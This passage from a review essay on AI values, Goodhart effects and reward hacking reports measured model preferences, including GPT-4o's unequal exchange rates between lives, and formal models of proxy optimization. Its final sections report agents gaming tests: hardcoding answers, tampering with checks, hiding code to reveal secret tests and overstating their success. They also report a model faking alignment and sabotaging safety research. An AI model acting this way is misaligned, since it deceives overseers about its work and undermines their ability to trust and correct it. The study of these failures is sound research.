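Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to a point. If the clinic's average is 1, the library's is 0, and σ² is 0.5 for both, the model should pick the clinic 84 per cent of the time. Unlike the Bradley–Terry formula, this one allows a model's choices to be more consistent for some outcomes than for others.

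To check that the formula would not fit just anything, Mazeika and colleagues also fitted it to random answers.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on new pairs that the fitted utilities predict | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |

Confidence is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome. Random answers usually score above 50 per cent because they seldom split evenly.

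A single scale fitted the preferences of more capable models better. The correlation between the fit and a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 0.76. The probability of a preference cycle among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. More capable models were also more confident in their preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign that those preferences are more complete.

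The researchers also asked models to choose between gambles, which developers seldom ask annotators to do. From a model's choices, they estimated the utility it assigned to a gamble such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", then compared this with the average utility of the two prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between gap and capability. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

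### Exchange rates between lives

If one utility function covers everything, it implies rates of exchange. To find them, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in an outcome and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If the curve for one country is ln N + 2.3 and the curve for another is ln N, one life in the first country scores 2.3. Ten lives in the second score about the same, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

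Using this method, they report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which uses a similar method, puts the widest gap in the original results at about 20 American lives to one Nigerian life. GPT-4o may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

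The shape of the curve is also odd. On a logarithmic curve, going from ten lives saved to 100 adds the same utility as going from one to ten. An agent that applied the curve to gambles would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and tossing a coin to save either one or 100. Few utilitarians would accept that, since the coin toss saves about 50 people on average.

### Wording, order and the option to decline

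The question describes each option as an observation about the world, so a model might treat it as news. News that someone has recovered from a fatal illness may be more informative about a country with few hospitals than about one with many. The reported order fits this explanation, since it runs roughly from poorer countries to richer ones, with Nigeria and Pakistan at the top and Britain and the United States at the bottom. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their question sets no shared baseline, so a model that assumes doctors have already cured cancer may give a low score to the news that they have.

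When one critic reworded the question to make clear that only one of the two outcomes would happen, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. Mazeika replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, but he agreed that the models have no single utility function. He also said that letting a model reason before it answers brings its exchange rates between lives much closer to one for one.

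When other researchers gave GPT-4o a "neutral" option, it consistently rated human lives as equal. The model might have learned in training to say this regardless of its other dispositions. But a ten-to-one rate that appears only when the model has to pick a letter is weak evidence that it has a settled view about whose life is worth more.

The order of the options also affects the answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because the utilities fit much better when such answers count as an even split.

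That is a good reason to average over the two orders, but it doesn't show that the models are indifferent. A single scale has to treat any pair without a winner as a near tie, so the fit would improve in the same way if the model didn't rank the two options. Improving one option slightly, as with the library's reading garden, would help to distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking.

### Models released in 2026

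Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, used improvements of this kind to test newer models. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and had the models compare every version with 30 fixed outcomes. A model should choose a better version over a given fixed outcome at least as often as it chooses a worse version. If it prefers an ordinary clinic to the library, and a well-equipped clinic to an ordinary one, but the library to the well-equipped clinic, then its preferences form a cycle.

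When the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. They did much worse when comparing those versions with other outcomes. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a model chose every better version at least as often as every worse one.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
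| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than the middle one, so Ajayi and colleagues doubt that models become more coherent as they get larger. Their comparison covers a narrower range of models than the 2025 study, which included very small models and went up to GPT-4o. Coherence may rise steeply among weak models and then level off. Reasoning improved coherence in every GPT-5.4 model but not in GLM-4.5.

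The test is strict. Most of the curves rose overall, but a single dip among seven versions counts as a failure. It is also lenient in one way, because a model that always answered "A" would choose every version half the time and pass with a curve that never dips.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was nearly flat. We would expect a flat curve if its options were incomparable, but also if one outcome were so much better that improving the other made no difference. The second explanation seems likelier, because the models in this study usually chose the same side nearly every time.

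Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether models' preferences change with the task they are doing. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other contexts.

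The models could have been guessing what a school essay ought to say, or their preferences could have changed. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish the two. Either way, the town couldn't use a rate measured in one setting to predict what its agent would do in another.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted a mixture of several rankings to the choices of seven models on four tasks. The mixture often explained inconsistencies in those choices better than a single utility function did. An adviser who prefers whichever meeting place is nearest that day similarly ranks the places differently on different days.

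*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains why a utility function can easily fit a language model's choices. A language model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. When the answer is a single letter, this conversion is exactly a standard economic formula for choice with random variation, in which the scores are utilities. The model's answers to any one question therefore fit a utility function by construction. A harder test is whether the utilities stay the same when the options change. Suppose a model picks a clinic over a library with a garden at odds of three to one. Adding the same library without the garden as a third option should not change those odds. In the paper's experiments, adding an option that was plainly worse than another routinely changed the odds between the original options.

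The models released this year have a fairly stable broad ranking of outcomes, but their finer rankings and exchange rates depend on the context and the options offered.

### What a good fit means for the argument

These results support the decision theorist's reply to Finnis. A utility function can represent most of GPT-4o's choices even if the model never measured health or knowledge in any unit. Mazeika and colleagues make a similar point when they call utilities a "coordinate system" for whatever values an agent holds.

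For the same reason, a good fit does not show that a model has found a common measure of goods. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in such things as income, longevity and working conditions. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. One likely reason is that the model had learned what people typically prefer, which usually predicts a person's choice better than one other person's preferences do. Finnis can accept this, because people's commitments give goods a relative weight for them, and a model can learn the typical weights even if the goods themselves have none.

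The choice of outcomes also makes the fit look better than it is. A list that includes kayaks and asteroid strikes contains many pairs in which one option is clearly better, and a single ranking should handle those well even if Koons's limited claim is true. If the claim is true, the ranking should do worse on closer choices. Trhlik and colleagues found a stable broad order with shifting details, which matches this expectation, but ordinary noise also has the most effect when two options are close.

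The strongest reason for caution is that a forced choice hides incomparability in models, as it does in people. Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent might have "preferential gaps", but a model that can only answer "A" or "B" cannot report one. A model's confidence in its answers also doesn't show whether its preferences are complete. An agent that was indifferent between every pair of outcomes would have complete preferences and the lowest possible confidence, while another might have learned to answer firmly on questions where it has no stable view. A better experiment would let models decline to choose, as some of the experiments on people did.

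### If models come to have one scale

Developers can push a model towards a single scale. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* trained an open model to follow a chosen utility function, then recovered the model's attitude to risk from its choices on menus it had not seen in training. If agents end up acting on one utility function, Finnis's objection will apply to them as well as to the reward signal used to train them.

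It isn't yet clear how far measured preferences guide action. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. Earlier work it reviews found that a model's preferences predicted its advice about donations and its refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well it did its tasks.

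If an agent did act on its exchange rates, most people would object to its trading ten American lives for one Japanese life because the rate is unequal. Finnis would also object to a rate of one to one, since an agent that maximized at that rate would kill one innocent person to save two. Mazeika and colleagues concede that utilities are awkward for absolute rules, such as a ban on killing innocent people, because utilities can express them only with infinite values.

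The complaint that nobody with authority chose the weights would also become stronger, since no developer, annotator or council decided on ten to one. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and suspect that the cause is overlap in their training text.

"Utility Engineering: Analyzing and Controlling Emergent Value Systems in AIs" proposes replacing a language model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly. In its experiment, a language model played six citizens for each question, using profiles from the US census, and a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, was trained to match their votes. The smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The paper presents this only as a proof of concept, and simulated citizens have no more authority over a town than paid annotators do. If a town held a real assembly instead,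 its residents would have more reason to obey an agent that weighed goods as the assembly did.

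## Mathematical models of maximizing an incomplete measure of value

An agent trained on the votes of a real citizens' assembly would learn only about the goods the assembly was asked about. If nobody asked about beauty, the agent's utility function would leave it out. Several mathematical models describe what happens when an agent maximizes an incomplete utility function.

### Value fragility

The models grew out of an argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He argues that the far future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition, so it replays one excellent experience forever. Another mind values the feeling of having made a discovery, but not discoveries, so it produces the feeling without discovering anything.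 He also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries but is not conscious, though he is unsure whether such a mind is possible.

LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares human values to a phone number. Dialing nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to the friend being called.

Yudkowsky thinks that more than one possible omission would ruin the future, though not that every omission would. He also does not expect such a mind to correct itself, because its goals would give it no reason to. But most of his defence of the claim is in his earlier writing rather than the essay, and the phone number comparison favours it, since a soup with nine of its ten ingredients is usually still decent. The models are meant to specify when an omission is disastrous.

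### Leaving out a good that competes for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who relies on a robot to improve the world. A list of numerical attributes, each with a lower limit, describes the world. Raising any attribute increases the person's utility but uses more resources, and only states within a fixed resource limit are possible. The robot maximizes a proxy for that utility that depends on only some of the attributes.

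"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a robot that maximizes a proxy covering only some of the attributes people value. It proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower limit there. If a missing attribute, such as beauty, were still above its limit, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the robot would not yet have reached its maximum.

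Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy adds up only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, in which no attribute can fall below 0.

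| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Robot has spent the unused budget | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Robot continues | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early in the path, the proxy is a good guide to utility, but later it keeps rising while utility falls. This is a Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a proxy stops being a good guide once somebody optimizes it hard.

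Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which the harm has no limit. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, a condition they call compactness. Given some technical assumptions, this holds when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, the lower limit of some omitted attribute must be low enough. Then the robot eventually reduces the person's utility below any given level, however low.

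### Neth's objections

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the result about omitted attributes but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for harm. He imagines that we care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and that utility is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them so that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty. A robot that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, for a utility of 4.25. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a utility of 6, but a gain if it started with 2 of each, for a utility of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not predict whether the proxy does harm. When the world starts with 2 of each, the robot stops before utility falls below its starting level because beauty cannot go below 0.

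Compactness also rules out every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth finds this restriction implausible, since maximizing a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a worst possible outcome.

He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its lower limit now and every possible state in which it is at that limit is worse than the present. When the condition holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The world that starts with 3 of each meets the condition, because no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but the world that starts with 2 of each does not.

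This condition is better, partly because a council could apply it to its own town by asking whether the proxy omits anything whose complete loss no gain elsewhere could make up for. But like the original theorem, it concerns only where optimization ends. A proxy might serve a town well for years before then, and the model doesn't determine how many.

### Proxies that rank outcomes correctly

A proxy can mislead even when it ranks every outcome correctly. In 2022, Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger called a proxy hackable if some change in an agent's behaviour would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Skalse and colleagues showed that essentially no pairs of reward functions are unhackable.

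In an invented example, the true reward is 10 for a clinic, 9 for a library and 0 for an empty site, while the proxy reward is 10, 5 and 0. An agent that plans to build the library expects a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 9. Switching to a plan that has a 60 per cent chance of producing the clinic and otherwise leaves the site empty raises the expected proxy reward to 6 but lowers the expected true reward to 6.

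The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if it rewards even one harmful change. An agent that could build the clinic for certain would do so under either reward.

### One mistake can be enough

Cross and colleagues ask whether a test before deployment could catch a dangerous agent. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states. The researchers and the agent each rate every state from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. The test guarantees that the two ratings differ on at most a certain share of states. An agent's ratings are catastrophic if optimizing them ever harder brings the researchers' expected rating down to that of the worst state.

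If people do not rate any state as perfect, a catastrophic agent can provably pass any test that allows even one disagreement. The example used with the proof is an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

| Setting | Human rating | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
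| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings, so it passes a test that tolerates 25 per cent disagreement. We can work out what it does using one of their models of an optimizer, which multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(kg), where g is the agent's rating and k is its optimizing power, and rescales the products to add up to 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the results are as follows.

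| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Expected human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

An agent with the correct ratings would reach an expected human rating of 0.87 at a power of 10.

If people rated the first setting as perfect, the agent would have to be wrong about that setting too to prefer the crash, since otherwise the crash could only tie with it. So a test can be more lenient when people regard many states as perfect. This helps little in a large world with no perfect state. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and the test would have to rule out a mistake about every one of them.

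In a further model, the states vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. The test allows the agent's ratings to differ slightly from human ratings anywhere, but to differ greatly only in a small region. Cross and colleagues prove that however strict the test is, some catastrophic agent passes it. This agent's ratings are close to the human ones almost everywhere, but they spike to 1 in a tiny region around the state that people rate lowest, and a sufficiently powerful optimizer ends up there.

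They admit that such ratings are not particularly natural, and that their proofs show only that catastrophic agents exist, not that training is likely to produce one. This is a serious limitation, because each proof places the mistake where it does the most damage. If the railway agent had wrongly given a perfect rating to turning only train 2, people would have lost 0.2 instead of 0.9. The theorems are still a good reason not to rely on a test alone.

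### All the goods, with the wrong weights

Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that cares about every attribute people care about, but trades them off at different rates than people do. Such an agent ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that some agent of this kind will reduce human value to a given level if and only if the frontier contains a state with value that low. For example, a restaurant's agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and leave nobody satisfied. Such an agent can reach the worst possible outcome only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape.

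A proxy can also reward something that is only a means. In the model from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for an intermediate step can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. Suppose the town's agent earns 100 for finishing a building and 5 for each month it spends raising money. After each building, it has to do 50 months of other work before it can raise money again. It would average about 2 a month if it built whenever it could, but it earns 5 a month by raising money forever, so it never builds anything. Finnis could call this a mistake without measuring anything, because money is not a basic good.

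### Quantilizers

In the railway model, harm grows with optimizing power, so an agent that optimized less would do less damage. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed such a design, called the quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options. Like a satisficer, it does not have to choose the highest-scoring option.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans. It rates 999 of them correctly, from 0.1 to 99.9 in steps of 0.1. The remaining plan would be a disaster worth −1,000, but the agent rates it 100.

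| The agent picks from | Chance of the disaster | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top plan | 100% | −1,000 |
| The top 1% | 10% | −10 |
| The top 10% | 1% | 84 |
| The top 50% | 0.2% | 73 |

An agent that picks from the top tenth of the list is at most ten times as likely to choose any given plan as one that picks from the whole list. The design therefore works well if disasters are rare on that list. It would not have helped much on the railway, where the crash was one of four settings and an agent picking from the top two would cause it half the time. Small risks also accumulate, so if each choice from the top tenth carried an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster, an agent that made 100 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. To choose the right fraction, a designer has to know roughly how common and how bad the disasters are.

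### Whether there is a true value to miss

Apart from the result about omitted attributes, these models compare what the agent maximizes with a true utility function. The view behind them is that this function exists but is too complicated to write down. Neth sets aside the question of how to combine different dimensions of value, since his problem arises even if there is a correct way to trade them off. Finnis denies that there is a correct way, so on his view no amount of work could produce the function.

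Goodhart effects and incommensurability can occur separately. Teaching to the test is a Goodhart effect even though it involves only one good, knowledge. An agent that weighs health and knowledge exactly as its council decided produces no Goodhart effect, even though the two goods have no common unit.

They can also occur together, because a proxy can miss what people have committed themselves to. If a council's commitments settle every trade-off it faces, a utility function can represent them, and the models apply with that function in place of true utility. Neth allows his function to represent many kinds of value. So someone who agrees with Finnis can use these models to study an agent meant to carry out the council's resolution. The models are less useful to a council that has not yet made one.

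### Stating the loss good by good

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes does not depend on any assumptions about what those attributes are worth, because its proof uses only the costs and the proxy. Suppose the town's agent controls a yearly budget, and its reward covers health and knowledge but not beauty. If its optimization converges, beauty will end at the lowest possible level, whatever beauty is worth. Residents can describe the loss by pointing to the closed theatre and the neglected park, without having to subtract it from the gains in health.

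The model assumes that each good comes in amounts. Finnis doubts this, since he thinks even two holidays can lack a common measure. But the residents need only agree that some changes, such as closing the theatre without replacing it, leave less of a good.

Finnis would find it harder to say that the town is worse off overall. If health has improved at all, his strong claim about incomparability prevents him from ranking the new state below the old one. He can still criticize the decision, because one of his requirements is not to ignore a basic good arbitrarily. A developer who left beauty out of the reward because it was hard to measure ignored it arbitrarily, unlike a council that closes the theatre to keep its only clinic open.

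People who accept only the limited claim, that some pairs of options are incomparable, can still rank other pairs. Neth points out that Actual Balance requires states to be ordered from better to worse, but that the order may leave some pairs unranked. In a version of his example that replaces happiness with health, a town starts with 3 units of health and 3 of beauty and ends with 4.25 of health and none of beauty. Some councillors count health double, so for them the total falls from 9 to 8.5. Others count beauty double, so for them it falls from 9 to 4.25. The whole council can agree that the town is worse off without agreeing on a rate of exchange between health and beauty. It would stop agreeing if one councillor valued a unit of health at more than 2.4 units of beauty.

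### Different remedies

If the right number exists but is hard to find, developers should look for better approximations. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining from the robot if she regularly changes the proxy to cover the attributes that matter most at the time. This requires that the robot not waste resources or change the world too fast for her to react. If the robot can also leave the attributes outside the proxy untouched, a version of this method leads to the best possible state.

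Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, and that someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests stopping the robot when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. But people may notice the harm late, or blame the robot for harm it didn't cause.

If no right number exists, better data will not help developers find one. The council could instead set a floor for each good, such as a minimum budget for the arts. In Neth's example, the robot that maximizes happiness stops at 4.25 of happiness and 0 of beauty without a floor, and at 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty when beauty must be at least 2. The council can describe each floor in terms of one good. But every euro it reserves for the arts is unavailable to the clinic, so setting the floor is a commitment that no calculation can make for the council.

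A quantilizer helps limit the harm from errors in the reward model's score, but it still ranks plans by that score. If the reward model favours clinics, the top tenth of the town's plans may all be for clinics. On Finnis's view, the agent would do better to find good plans of each kind and let the council choose among them.

The two views also differ about an agent that counts every good. Cross and colleagues treat an agent on the wrong part of the Pareto frontier as having the wrong weights, which better training might correct. Finnis can agree that the agent should discard any plan that another dominates, but he would deny that comparing the remaining plans reveals a correct point on the frontier. Fairness and the rule against deception might exclude some of those plans, and the council would have to choose from the rest.

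## Overoptimization in experiments and in deployed agents

Models of an agent that maximizes an incomplete proxy predict that true value rises at first and then falls. To test this on a language model, researchers need the true value of many thousands of answers, and having people supply it would be expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of the people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

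They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The researchers measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the probabilities of the model's answers move away from their starting values. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

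Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers estimated α and β from the data. Scores are measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, with 0 as the starting model's average. The table shows the best-of-n curve for invented values, where α is 1 for both reward models and β is 0.25 for the small one and 0.2 for the larger one.

| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Gold score, small reward model | Gold score, larger reward model |
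|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 | 0.80 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the scores for n up to 60,000. In their experiments β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so a larger reward model gave a later and higher peak. The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

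The usual penalty for drifting from the starting behaviour did not prevent this decline. It only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

They blame the decline mainly on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. They had seen language models produce very long answers for this reason.

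### Later versions of the experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that don't use a reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. So leaving out an explicit reward score doesn't prevent overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much more comparisons help, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a formula. In their simplified theory, the gain in gold score can be no larger than

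σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With 100,000 comparisons and p at 0.01, the limit stops rising once K reaches about 7.6. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 14 per cent.

The measured gains closely followed the square root of log M as the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted answers that a model had already written. They did not train a new model or use human judgments, and they leave both for future work.

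### Rare, enormous errors

Smooth curves like these depend on the assumption that the reward model's errors are moderate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are uncommon but not extremely rare.

Suppose the starting model gives a certain nonsensical answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. If training raises its frequency to once in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 10, while the divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006. A penalty on divergence would barely discourage this change, even though 999 answers in 1,000 would be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, some model gets arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily little divergence while being no more useful than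 the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's quality, weakening the penalty makes the model as useful as you like.

They then examined two real reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best string 1 per cent of the time would have added about 13 units of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so the search found no disastrous spike like those in Cross and colleagues' proofs. These results are reassuring about the two models but are weaker evidence about others, particularly since Kwa and colleagues think errors in practice are not independent of quality.

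### Agents that game their tests

Since 2025, most of the evidence has come from agents that write code or use a computer and whose reward comes from an automatic test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that write the expected answers into their programs, tamper with the tests or look up published solutions.

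Telling the agent not to game the task has had little effect. Rogero reproduces a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which the agent gamed the task in 80 per cent of attempts under the original instructions, 80 per cent when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended.

Training on tests can also affect what a model does elsewhere. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers at Anthropic gave a model hints about manipulating rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. According to a summary of their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, the model began faking agreement with its developers' aims in 50 per cent of responses and sabotaging safety research in 12 per cent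 of cases, though nobody had trained it to do either. Rogero adds that further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Telling the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable mostly prevented the sabotage and deception, though the model gamed the tests as often as before. One plausible reason is that gaming a test teaches a model to break instructions only when the instructions forbid gaming. This would also explain why, according to The Decoder's headline, strict prohibitions made matters worse.

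*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same protection by changing what a model believes. The study trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented test-gaming as compatible with good behaviour. It then had the model practise on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass these by, for example, ending the program before any test ran. The documents did not prevent the wider bad behaviour.

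OpenAI's results were milder. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that deception about tools rose in a small reasoning model as it learned to game unit tests and fell in a comparison model that did not. The paper claims only that gaming causes *some* misaligned behaviours. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found warning signs before the gaming became regular, including reasoning about the gap between passing the tests and being correct. These signs predicted how severe the gaming would be. They also correlated with misbehaviour outside coding, though this does not establish causation.

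Turner expected that trained agents generally would not aim at reward. But Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research tested what the model o3 did when people's instructions conflicted with what the grading algorithm would score highly. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. This supports the original wording of the objection to a single reward, in which the agent itself tries to get as much reward as possible. The finding may not apply to the town's agent, which has no grader when it decides between the clinic and the library, although an agent that has learned to look for a grader might act as if there were one.

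### Current agents

Test-gaming is now common enough to spoil measurements of what agents can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts such attempts.

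| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

METR normally counts them as failures, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust.

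Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for similar behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. When asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss cases.

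The Center for AI Safety's wider test, *CheatBench* (2026), plants opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task, including mathematical research and office work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok, with Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent. A low rate shows only that a model seldom cheated when given these particular opportunities.

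Such behaviour also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce found that agents in real coding sessions often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2 per cent of the sessions severe. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the most common reason they gave for joining in was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

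Proxies also fail where no test is available. OpenAI wanted some of its models to have a "nerdy" personality and trained a reward model to recognize it. Rogero reports that this reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The language models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained newer models on those answers, so the habit spread.

METR's update of November 2026 compares tasks that a program can check with tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on long tasks but remained weaker on those that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and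 colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure.

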